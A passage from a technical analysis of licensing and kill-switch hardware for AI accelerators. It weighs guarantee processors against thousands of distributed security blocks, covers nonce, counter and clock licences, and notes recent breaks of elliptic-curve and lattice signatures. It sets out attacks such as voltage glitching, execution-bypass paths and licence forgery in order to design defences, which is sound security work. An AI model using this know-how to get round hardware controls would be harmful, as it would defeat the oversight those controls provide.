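| Network interface | Weakest, because the owner can swap the card | Traffic between servers, plus memory it reads on request | Most delay is tolerable | Least |

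The memory stack is the most unusual place to put the guarantee processor. Today's stacks have little or no programmable logic, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to make AI calculations more efficient. A guarantee processor there could take snapshots of a model in progress, and the same design could work with several companies' accelerators. But it would depend on a product the memory makers have not finished, and it would have to handle the heaviest traffic in the system.

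The choice between the main die and a separate chip is less clear. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues favoured a separate chip on the circuit board because they thought outsiders could audit it more easily than a block buried in Nvidia's secret design, and that several accelerators could share it. But in *flexHEG*, a talk from February 2025, David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), one of the report's four authors, explains that the original design used a separate die because the team planned to demonstrate it with a current Nvidia processor. A future chip could have the secure processor in an isolated area of the main die, as many Intel processors do with Intel's Management Engine.

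In their 2025 study, Petrie and Aarne also rate integration into the accelerator best for security and data access. They suggest making the guarantee processor a distinct block so that anyone can inspect its plans, even if the rest of the chip stays secret. This seems a reasonable compromise for export controls, where the issuer probably already trusts the American chipmaker. A rival government would be harder to persuade, because it would have to believe that the secret part of the chip contains no way around the open part.

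### Why a circuit on the same masks is hard to leave out

A chip factory prints each layer of a chip using a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. If the guarantee processor is part of that pattern, every chip made with those masks includes it. Producing the accelerator without it would take a different set of masks and another production run, which is far beyond a smuggler's means. The processor still has to be switched on, and the chip must not leave the factory with a debugging mode that bypasses it.

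A chiplet or a part on the circuit board comes from a different production line, so it has the same gap before assembly as a retrofitted part. If a large manufacturer made a million accelerators and thieves diverted 1% before assembly, the thieves would have the 10,000 unrestricted chips that Petrie's criterion is meant to prevent.

As a remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator can't operate without its own secure processor. They leave open how to do this. One way would be for the accelerator to send out a random number at start-up and run only if the reply had the right processor's signature. The accelerator would then need a protected circuit on its main die to check the signature and block the chip if the check failed. Since that circuit would already be most of a security module, putting the licence check there too would be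 simpler and would leave one less part to steal or replace.

A separate chip makes more sense when the accelerator's designer won't cooperate or when independent inspection matters more than theft.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A design team could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust that Petrie and Aarne point to. OpenTitan provides secure boot, key management and basic cryptography, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* announced in March 2026 that the first OpenTitan chips had gone on sale inside Chromebooks, after seven years of development by Google and its partners. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the chips, and Google also plans to use them in its data centres.

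OpenTitan's independent testing and its signature support are particularly useful for licensing. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, attacked both early and production chips in a laboratory. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, by Fraunhofer AISEC, reports that the tests assumed a strong attacker and led to several improvements. heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* reports that the chip supports Sphincs+, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. That resistance matters because accelerators stay in use for years, and their owners can't replace a signature checker that is part of the silicon.

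The Chromebook version of OpenTitan is a separate chip, but an accelerator would need something more like Darjeeling, an OpenTitan design meant to go inside a larger chip. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. Provisioning is the step in which a manufacturer gives each chip its identity and keys. Caliptra is also meant to go inside larger data-centre chips, so it may suit an accelerator better than the Chromebook chip does, but its record in shipped products is less clear.

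Both designs could check the signatures on firmware and licences, protect keys and generate nonces, but the team would still have to add the licence rules, the meter and a mechanism to stop the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor, possibly based on OpenTitan, would take 10 to 40 person-years. OpenTitan would be too slow to repeat a useful share of a GPU's calculations, but a simple licence check doesn't require repeating them.

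### The unmeasured cost of mediating all traffic

The interlock's effect on performance is much less certain. Nobody is publicly known to have measured it with an interlock handling all the traffic of a data-centre accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo calling for work on the idea, predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept was already under way, using ordinary parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit.

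Petrie and Aarne offer a rough calculation for encryption. They assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations, and that an H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 such operations a second. The share of the chip's computing power needed is then

bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | Bytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the network | 128 billion | 0.5% |
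| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 billion | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would normally accept 1% to 2% in extra cost, perhaps 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. Computing power and cost are not the same, but the comparison suggests that encrypting NVLink traffic would need a legal requirement and encrypting all memory traffic would need a treaty or something like it.

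The real figures could be lower because the calculation treats encryption as ordinary arithmetic, and circuits built for the purpose should need less power and space. These circuits can also do most of the work before the data arrives, which would keep the delay very short. But Petrie and Aarne note that encrypting PCIe traffic in the H100's confidential-computing mode adds latency. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Helios Secure Processor IP* describes a commercial circuit that sits between a processor and its memory controller and encrypts every read and write. So the arrangement is possible, but it would be much harder to build into an accelerator that moves 3 terabytes a second.

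Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing the work by authenticating only a random selection of data blocks and putting fake signatures on the rest, so that an attacker can't tell which signatures are real. If the receiver checked one block in a hundred, an attacker who altered 500 blocks would have only about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. However, the data would no longer be secret, and it would be harder to prove that the system is secure.

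For a simple offline licence, even this is probably unnecessary. The interlock could let data through while the licence is current and stop it afterwards, without encrypting anything. Most of the cost comes from finding out what the accelerator is doing, so a team that only wants chips to stop when their licences expire should be able to avoid that cost, as long as it can protect the interlock.

### A single point of failure

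Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than a more scattered design but creates a single point of failure. Engineers can concentrate their best defences on one small area, but attackers also know exactly where to look. If someone finds a flaw in the processor's firmware, the same exploit could unlock every chip of that model at almost no cost per chip.

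The best answer to firmware flaws is to keep the firmware small and prove that it is correct. Davidad cites a DARPA project from the 2010s as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make the proofs much less work. The plain security module suits this approach better than a guarantee processor, which has to interpret whole AI workloads and so needs far more code. The guarantee processor's rules may also change from year to year, so engineers would have to keep proving new versions correct. A proof of the code would not reveal a mistake in the rules. Davidad is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

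To protect against physical faults, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following their majority vote. A single well-timed voltage pulse would then be less likely to produce a false approval, and a backdoor in one manufacturer's processor would not be enough to unlock the accelerator. They acknowledge that extra processors could make sabotage easier, since a compromised one might be used to disrupt the chip. An attacker who could edit the circuit that combines the votes, or force its output to "run", would also not need to defeat any of the processors.

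## Spreading the check across thousands of small circuits

When a central processor, or a group of three that vote, checks the licence, a single signal lets the accelerator run, and an attacker only has to force that signal. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block checks its own licence and performs a small part of the chip's ordinary work. Nothing combines their decisions into a single signal that an attacker could force.

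Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to get past thousands of them without damaging the chip. The argument is strong for attacks on one block at a time, but much weaker if all the blocks have the same flaw or the chip can do useful work without them.

### What one block does

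A block contains a random number generator, the issuer's public key, a circuit that checks signatures and a counter that holds the usage allowance. It also contains what Petrie calls essential logic, part of the chip's normal circuitry that works only while the allowance is above zero.

Almost any logic will do, provided the chip can't work properly without it. Petrie suggests addition circuits, or the switches that route data. Data crosses a chip in packets, each with a destination address written in binary. A very simple switch reads the first bit of the address and sends the packet left if it is 0 and right if it is 1. Inside a security block, the switch would work like this:

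1. The chip powers on and the block's allowance is zero. A packet addressed 0110 arrives, and the switch does not forward it.
2. The block outputs a nonce and receives a licence for three packets. It checks the licence and raises its allowance to three.
3. The switch sends packet 0110 left, 1011 right and 0001 left. The allowance falls by one each time and is now zero.
4. A fourth packet, 1100, has to wait until the block receives another licence.

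The circuits that need the fourth packet can't finish their calculation.

A real licence would cover far more than three packets. At the H100's top speed of 1,755 megahertz, a switch that forwarded one packet per clock cycle would use about 1.5 × 10^14 units of allowance a day, which fits in a 48-bit counter. Less busy switches would use less, so the busiest block on a necessary path would run out first and stall the rest. The issuer would therefore have to set allowances to suit that block.

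Because the switch is inside the block, an attacker can't simply remove the block. They have to keep the switch working while making it behave as though it still had an allowance. Petrie would place the switch's transistors right next to the security logic, so tampering with one risks ruining the other.

The chip also needs a way to collect the nonces and deliver the licences. Petrie suggests that one of the small controllers already on Nvidia's chips could do this. The controller needs little protection because it can't forge a licence. An attacker who took it over could lose or scramble the messages, but that would only leave the blocks unlicensed. An honest owner still needs the controller to be reliable, because the chip stops working if the controller fails.

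### Where the 0.5% comes from

The signature checker takes up nearly all of a block. Petrie's estimate starts with its size:

9,000 gates × 4 transistors per gate = 36,000 transistors, rounded up to 40,000 per block

40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

The H100's silicon die covers about 814 square millimetres. If the blocks were as dense as the rest of the chip, each would be a square about 20 micrometres across, and there would be one roughly every 0.3 millimetres in each direction.

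The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). Elliptic curves are the mathematics behind many public-key signatures. The processor takes up the area of 8,958 simple gates, but it uses 163-bit numbers, which give weaker protection than the 256-bit numbers now common. The complete signature processor in *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices* (Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber) uses 192-bit numbers and needs 11,686 gates. A licence that has to withstand a billion-dollar attack should use even longer numbers, so 9,000 gates is probably too few.

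This matters less than it might seem:

| Gates per block | Transistors per block | Share of an H100's transistors, for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 36,000 | 0.45% |
| 11,686 | 46,744 | 0.6% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 2.5% |

Even if the blocks had to be five times larger than Petrie's, ten thousand of them would take up about a fortieth of the chip. A team that couldn't spare that much area could use fewer blocks.

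The estimate doesn't include power, but the signature checkers probably won't use much because they can run slowly. Wenger and Hutter's processor draws 3.2 microwatts at 100 kilohertz, so 10,000 of them would draw 32 milliwatts, while an H100 uses hundreds of watts. At that speed, the main calculations in one licence check would take about six seconds, which hardly matters if the licence lasts a day. These figures are only a rough guide because they are for a much older manufacturing process and the shorter numbers.

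The essential logic has to run fast. At 1,755 megahertz, a signal has 0.57 nanoseconds to get through one stage before the next clock tick, and checking the allowance could use up some of that time. Petrie would put the blocks where signals normally arrive with time to spare. It is unknown whether a modern accelerator has thousands of such places, since the logic that all the chip's work depends on may well be what its engineers have already made as fast as they can.

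The blocks also need wiring to carry their messages. With 128-bit nonces, 10,000 blocks produce 160 kilobytes per chip in each round of licensing. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes would suit a chip with closer to a thousand blocks. A signature with 256-bit numbers takes up 64 bytes, so each chip must receive at least 640 kilobytes in return. A data centre with 10,000 chips would need 100 million nonces signed after a full restart, and the files would fit on an ordinary memory stick. However, Petrie notes that owners of isolated data centres may worry about data leaking out through these files, and random-looking numbers would be a good place to hide it.

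Engineering labour may be the largest cost left out. Chipmakers routinely build other companies' circuits into their designs, which Petrie takes as evidence that adding security blocks would be standard procedure. But putting thousands of blocks inside the working logic would affect how engineers arrange and connect the circuits around them, and Petrie accepts that this could complicate the work. No one has published an estimate of how many engineers the work would take or how much slower the finished chip would be.

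### How many blocks an attacker has to defeat

Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable most of them, which is an important difference.

Suppose an attacker can bypass a block with some fixed chance of success, and each failure ruins the essential logic in that block. If the chip needs all the blocks, the chance of ending up with a working chip is the chance for one block multiplied by itself once for every block:

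| Chance of success per block | 100 blocks needed | 1,000 blocks needed | 10,000 blocks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker who succeeds on each block 99.9% of the time would unlock most chips with 100 blocks, but with 10,000 blocks per chip they would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one they unlocked. This is the best case for Petrie's design. The cost per unlocked chip, which decides whether an attack can reach 10,000 chips, becomes enormous.

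The best case assumes that one ruined block ruins the whole chip, which may not be true of an accelerator. Accelerators contain many copies of the same computing unit, and manufacturers already sell chips with some defective units switched off. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, split evenly among 100 units. The same attacker would end up with about 90 working units and could switch off the other ten, keeping about nine-tenths of the chip's computing power.

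So the location of the blocks matters more than their number. A block inside a computing unit protects only that unit. Blocks in logic that all the units share, such as the routes between the units and memory, are much harder to work around. A design team should probably put many blocks in this shared logic, even though that is likely to make the timing problem worse.

### A flaw that every block shares

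This arithmetic does not apply if the attacker can defeat all the blocks in the same way. An elliptic-curve signature consists of two numbers, and the circuit should first reject it if either number is zero or too large. Without this step, the circuit may accept a pair of zeros as a valid signature on any licence. Some versions of Java had this flaw until Oracle fixed it in 2022.

If security blocks had the same flaw, an attacker could write their own licences for all 10,000 blocks on every chip of that model. This would be worse than a firmware flaw, because nobody can repair a circuit in a finished chip.

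Petrie's first defence is to keep the blocks small enough to audit and to prove mathematically that their logic is correct. The second is to put several independently designed types of block on each chip, so that an attacker needs a different exploit for each. Some types could use other signature methods, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others would remove a whole part of the main design:

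| Type of block | What it uses | What could defeat all blocks of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonces and public-key signatures | A predictable number generator or a broken signature method |
| No random numbers | A block ID and a licence counter in antifuses, with public-key signatures | A broken signature method or a way to stop the counter advancing |
| No public-key signatures | A secret key in each block and AES, a standard encryption method | A leak of the issuer's list of keys |
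| No cryptography | Thousands of secret bits in each block, some of which every licence has to contain | A leak of the issuer's list of bits |

The last two types keep secrets on the chip, so they lose an advantage of the main design, which keeps none there. Petrie would give every block different secrets, so that reading out one block would not unlock the others. The issuer would then have to guard a separate secret for each of these blocks on every chip it licensed.

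Their area is also less certain. For the secret-key type, Petrie cites an AES circuit of 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process. This must be a mistake, because that area fits only a few dozen gates and AES needs at least a couple of thousand. The block may still be small enough, but someone needs to redo the calculation. The types that use antifuses need up to about 10,000 of them per block, which the 0.5% estimate doesn't include.

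The protection added by using different types of block depends partly on where they are placed. Petrie wants several blocks to control every path through the chip. Each path should contain a mixture of types, because a flaw in one type would open any path that relied on that type alone. If the types are in separate regions, an attacker who defeats one type can use the region it controls.

It also depends on how independent the types really are. Suppose a billion-dollar project has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one type. With four types whose flaws have nothing to do with each other, the chance of defeating all four is

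0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

The true chance would be between 0.16% and 20%, probably well above the lower figure. Engineers who work from the same specification can misread it in the same way. All the blocks on a chip also share a power supply, so a sudden voltage change can disturb them together. Petrie suggests that each block run its critical checks at random times, which would make it hard to disturb thousands of them at the right moment.

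NVIDIA objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". Using thousands of varied blocks is a reasonable answer for the chip's circuits, but it doesn't help if someone steals the issuer's signing keys.

### Computing paths that no block controls

If the chip can do useful calculations along a path that no block controls, an attacker can rewrite their program to use that path without defeating any blocks. Petrie calls this execution bypass. Because it is a software attack, it takes little effort to repeat on every chip.

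If the blocks control only the circuits built for the large matrix multiplications in AI, an unlicensed chip could still run AI models on its ordinary arithmetic circuits, though more slowly. Those circuits can do the work because a matrix multiplication is a long series of ordinary multiplications and additions. An unlicensed chip could also run AI models if data could reach the matrix circuits by a second route that the designers added for testing.

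Looking for such paths also takes little effort, since an attacker can run thousands of different programs on one unlicensed chip and see which finish. AI models that write and test code would be well suited to this.

A simulation suggests how easily designers could miss a path. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, modelled an Nvidia A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, and cut back different parts of its memory system. They measured the effect on two stages of running a language model, reading the prompt and generating the answer:

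| Part reduced to one-eighth | Slowdown in reading the prompt | Slowdown in generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Clock speed of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% |

The shared cache is fast memory that all the computing units use. A team that tested its blocks only on prompt reading might conclude that controlling most of the cache was enough, and an unlicensed chip could then generate answers at almost full speed. The on-chip network is a better place for the blocks because prompt reading and answer generation both depend heavily on it. This indirectly supports Petrie's packet switch, since the network is made of such switches. However, the simulation slowed the network rather than blocking it, and did not include training.

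To prevent execution bypass, Petrie calls for an audit of the physical chip layout to confirm that several blocks control every computing and data path. Software could in principle do much of this by taking the complete circuit plan, deleting everything the blocks control, and searching for any remaining route from memory through an arithmetic circuit and back. But auditors would also have to consider test modes, small management processors and combinations of features that nobody meant to use together.

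*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that checking chips' security before manufacture is still labour-intensive and that flaws can stay hidden until chips are in use. It also covers how AI models can help, from planning tests to writing formal checks. AI models have to help with security blocks before production, because the manufacturer can't move the blocks afterwards.

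The audit only has to find paths that would give an attacker a useful fraction of the chip's normal speed. A thousandth is nearly worthless, but a fifth would defeat the purpose of the licence.

### Blocks, a central processor or existing counters

Ansari compares three ways to build metering and licensing into an accelerator: Petrie's distributed blocks, the central guarantee processor, and reusing the performance counters that GPUs already have. These counters track things like arithmetic operations and memory traffic.

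| | Distributed blocks | Central guarantee processor | Existing performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | An attacker has to defeat many separate circuits | Engineers can concentrate their defences in one place | Lowest cost, since the circuits already exist |
| Main weakness | Blocks are exposed all over the chip, with no single barrier around them | Single point of failure | Firmware can reach the counters, which were made for debugging |
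| Ansari's suggested use | None in the near-term combination | International verification | Domestic regulation of cooperative companies |

Ansari recommends the counters for the near term and guarantee processors in secure enclosures where the stakes are higher. This combination leaves out distributed blocks, partly because Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget for a block. In smartcards and payment terminals, protection against power measurements and voltage glitches takes a lot of extra space, which Petrie's estimate doesn't include.

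The criticism is only partly right. Much of a payment card's protection is meant to stop thieves from working out its secret key by measuring its power use or how long its calculations take. Petrie's main block has no secret key, but it needs protection against glitches, which could make it accept a bad licence. The blocks with stored secrets need both kinds of protection. As the earlier table shows, even a block with 200,000 transistors would be small enough, so the extra circuits are more of a problem for the engineers' workload than for the size of the chip.

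Ansari's combination suits data centres that inspectors visit better than it suits smuggled chips. Once a smuggler has opened the enclosure, the central processor is a single target in a known place. If the chip used distributed blocks instead, the smuggler would still have to change thousands of separate circuits on every chip. Of the three designs, only distributed blocks get much of their security from the number of circuits an attacker has to change.

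The two stronger designs could work together. The security blocks would decide only whether the chip may run, and a central processor would enforce any rules on what it may run. Petrie suggests that later blocks could restrict a chip to particular AI models, but doesn't say how. A processor with updatable firmware seems better suited to that, since the rules are likely to change after the chip is made. Someone who broke into the processor could evade its rules, but the chip would still stop when the blocks ran out of licences.

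### What researchers have built since

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known prototype or published simulation of distributed security blocks. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", which corresponds to level 2 or 3 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness.

The closest working design uses a centralised check. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, adds a kill switch to two open-source GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch scans data on its way to memory for a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. If the message passes a check using a stored secret key and is not a repeat, the switch disables or slows the GPU. Forzani wrote the design in the detailed form that engineers use to generate a chip's circuits and verified that it worked, but did not manufacture it.

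The result gives some support to Petrie's area estimate. Forzani's authentication circuit would take up less than one part per million of a GPU's die, so 10,000 copies would occupy less than 1%. It authenticated a message in about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond on an H100. But secret-key authentication needs much less calculation than a public-key signature, so these figures are weak evidence about Petrie's main block. The switch is also triggered by an "off" command, so it is not a dead man's switch.

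Ma and Forzani's throttles are closer to the essential-logic half of the problem. Each switches on within one clock cycle and would need at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to a GPU. They criticise complete shutdown as too blunt because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. That criticism is fair for the case they consider, an AI model misbehaving on a lawfully owned machine, but weaker for a stolen chip, where the aim is to stop all work. They also assume that the attacker can't alter the chip's hardware, so their simulation doesn't test the main reason for having thousands of blocks.

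Petrie is still working on the idea. *James Petrie*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists building hardware-level off-switches among Petrie's current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The profile does not mention a finished prototype.

A team could run a useful first test without making a new chip. It could add a few hundred security blocks to an open design such as VortexGPU and measure how much they slow it down. It could then give outside programmers a simulated copy without a licence and pay them for any useful calculation they managed to run. A small open GPU is much simpler than an H100, so a good result would not prove that the method works on an H100, but a bad result would be useful to have before a chipmaker spent years on the full design.

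## Making licences impossible to reuse or forge

An owner can try to get past the licence check by reusing an old licence or forging a new one, wherever the check is on the chip. These attacks need separate defences. A chip that only checks signatures will accept the same genuine licence every day, and putting a unique number on each licence doesn't help if the owner can sign new ones.

### What a licence contains

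The message in a licence for one security block can fit in 30 bytes, with 8 to identify the block, 16 for its nonce and 6 for the allowance. The issuer signs these fields together, so the owner can't move an allowance from one block to another. The block already has its own identity and nonce, so the issuer only has to return the allowance and the signature. Together these take 70 bytes with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature in Petrie's main 2025 design.

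Petrie's main block has a nonce but no identity. Adding an identity means fusing a number into each chip, but it limits the damage if the random number generator fails. If an attacker found a way to make every block's generator output only zeros, then without identities they could reuse one licence for a nonce of zeros in every block of every chip, rather than only in the block it was issued for.

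The message should also contain a fixed label that marks it as a licence. The issuer signs numbers that the owner supplies, so without a label an attacker might pass off part of another document as a nonce.

### Nonces, counters and clocks

Generating a random nonce takes very little silicon. Petrie cites a generator with about 70 transistors. It is a loop of logic gates whose output flips between 0 and 1 with slightly irregular timing. The block collects 128 of these bits and stores them in ordinary volatile memory. When the power goes off, the nonce and the allowance disappear, and any unused licence for the old nonce becomes invalid.

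An owner therefore can't build up a stock of licences. They can request the next one early and add it to the current allowance, but the size of the counter limits how much they can hold. In the earlier packet-switch example, the busiest switch used about 1.5 × 10^14 units a day. A 48-bit counter holds 2.8 × 10^14, so it would limit that switch to less than two days' work, as long as the block refuses any licence that would overflow the counter. However, even a one-minute power cut leaves an honest owner's chips idle until new licences arrive.

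The chance of a nonce repeating by accident is negligible. Petrie assumes a million chips whose blocks each use two licences a day for five years, and counts about 36 trillion past licences. That total is right for 10,000 blocks per chip:

10,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 36.5 trillion

The paper's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make the total 3.65 trillion. The slip hardly matters, because a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even with the larger total, the chance that a new nonce matches any past licence is about 1 in 10^25. If every block on all million chips drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be about 1 in 6 million.

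A designer shouldn't halve the nonce's length to 64 bits to save space, because each new nonce would then have a 1 in 500,000 chance of matching a past licence. An attacker who had collected all the past licences could make every block on a 10,000-block chip draw a new nonce each second, and one block would match about every 50 seconds.

The more serious risk is that an attacker interferes with the generator, for example by changing the chip's voltage, until it repeats its output. Petrie proposes combining several independent sources of randomness, so that the result stays unpredictable as long as one of them works.

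A counter in fuse memory removes the need for random numbers. The block burns one antifuse for each licence it uses, and its identity and the count together determine which licence it accepts next. If block 7041 has used 500 licences, it accepts only licence 501 for block 7041, and then only licence 502. A licence every day for five years would use 1,826 antifuses, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000.

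Each restart uses up another licence, and the 174 spare bits allow for about one restart every ten days. Ten thousand such blocks would need 20 million antifuses on each chip. Current GPUs may have no more than tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, so this is an option only for new designs.

Burning an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that supply. The count would then stay at 500, and licence 501 would work again. To prevent this, the block should burn the antifuse, read it back and add the allowance only if the bit has changed. The attacker would then have to interfere with the reading as well.

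Counter-based licences are predictable, so the issuer can sign a month's supply in advance. This suits a data centre with no internet connection, but its owner could keep using the chips for a month after the issuer decided to stop granting licences. In the 2024 firmware design, Petrie suggests that the issuer ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting more.

If the chip had a secure clock, a licence could have an end date. Reusing the licence before that date would do no harm, because it permits a period of use rather than an amount of work. The owner could restart the chip freely and store licences for months ahead. Unlike stored counter licences, these dated licences would expire even if the chip sat unused.

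The clock needs power while the chip is off, normally from a battery on the circuit board, which the chip's owner can remove. The owner can also slow the oscillator that drives the clock. If the clock runs at half speed, a one-month licence lasts two months. A clock that has lost power has to get the time from the issuer again, and it needs a nonce to tell a fresh message from an old recording, so the designer still has to build the nonce system.

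| | Random nonce | Counter in fuse memory | Secure clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in silicon | A small random number generator and 128 bits of ordinary memory | About 2,000 antifuses per block for daily licences, and a high-voltage supply | A protected oscillator, a time counter and backup power |
| At power-off | The nonce and the allowance disappear | The count stays, but the allowance disappears | The licence stays valid until its end date if the backup power lasts |
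| Licences stored ahead | No | Yes, as many as the issuer signs | Yes, each with its own dates |

Neither of Petrie's designs uses a calendar clock, which seems right for distributed blocks. Putting 10,000 battery-backed clocks on a chip would be impractical, and a single shared clock would bring back the single point of failure. A clock makes more sense in a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure. For the blocks, random nonces are the best default, with counters in some blocks in case the random numbers are predictable.

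### Why ECDSA is now a poor choice

None of this helps if an attacker can forge the signature. Petrie chose ECDSA because it is widely used and well tested, and because it fits in a small circuit. The 9,000-gate estimate is for a 163-bit curve, and stronger curves need more gates and more time. On a small processor that Wenger (2013) tested, the main calculation took 9.2 million clock cycles with a 160-bit curve and 34.9 million with a 256-bit one. That is nearly four times as long, but still acceptable for a block that checks one licence a day.

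A bigger problem is that a large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key. Nobody has such a computer yet, but NIST, the US standards agency, will deprecate elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Petrie expected new licensing hardware to take two to four years. A chip begun in 2027 might go on sale in 2030 and run until 2035, so NIST would be phasing out ECDSA throughout the chip's working life.

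Breaking the cryptography that protects licences may not take a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not named the algorithms, but they say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

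Cryptographers disagree about what the companies found. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, advises assuming that it affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older public-key method.

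A chip team doesn't need to know whether the pessimists are right. If they are, an attacker could work out the issuer's private key once and then sign licences for every chip that accepts that key's signatures. Even a $500 million calculation would cost $50,000 per chip across 10,000 chips, which a billion-dollar project could afford. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that the attacker would have to pay for a new calculation for each batch. This helps only while the calculation is expensive.

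If an algorithm is broken, a website's software can be replaced, but a circuit in a finished chip can't. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA as warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement". Hurst recommends asking vendors how they would change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its firmware. To change the algorithm in a security block, they would have to replace the chip.

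### What happened to lattice signatures in 2026

The obvious replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. It relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because some problems about them are extremely hard, such as finding unusually short distances between points. ML-DSA's lattices have a repeating structure that keeps its keys and calculations manageable but may also give attackers something to exploit.

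In July 2026, AI exploited such a structure in HAWK, another lattice signature that NIST was considering. HAWK would have appealed to chip designers because its signatures are about a quarter the size of ML-DSA's smallest. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found a hidden symmetry that halved its effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026). Doubling its key size would have restored the security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

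A chip with HAWK built in would not necessarily have become useless:

| Version of HAWK | Estimated attack cost before | Estimated attack cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test version | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The work needed to break the two larger versions is measured in basic logic operations, and both attacks remain far out of reach. Breaking the test version should take under four hours on one large server, according to The Hacker News. This is a good argument for giving a circuit that nobody can repair far more security than seems necessary. But a large margin doesn't protect against every discovery. Anthropic notes that SIKE, an earlier candidate based on different mathematics, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

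A result that Anthropic published in November is closer to ML-DSA. It is a quantum algorithm for problems on the family of lattices that ML-DSA uses, and its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than experts had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is no use against ML-DSA at present, since even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest version. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when one dimension of the structure, its degree, is extremely large, whereas ML-DSA fixes the degree at 256.

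NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That confidence is reasonable for software, and Valsorda is also telling people to move to ML-DSA as soon as possible. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and mentions separate work that slightly speeds up attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. A hardwired block can follow all of these recommendations except the last.

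### Hash-based signatures

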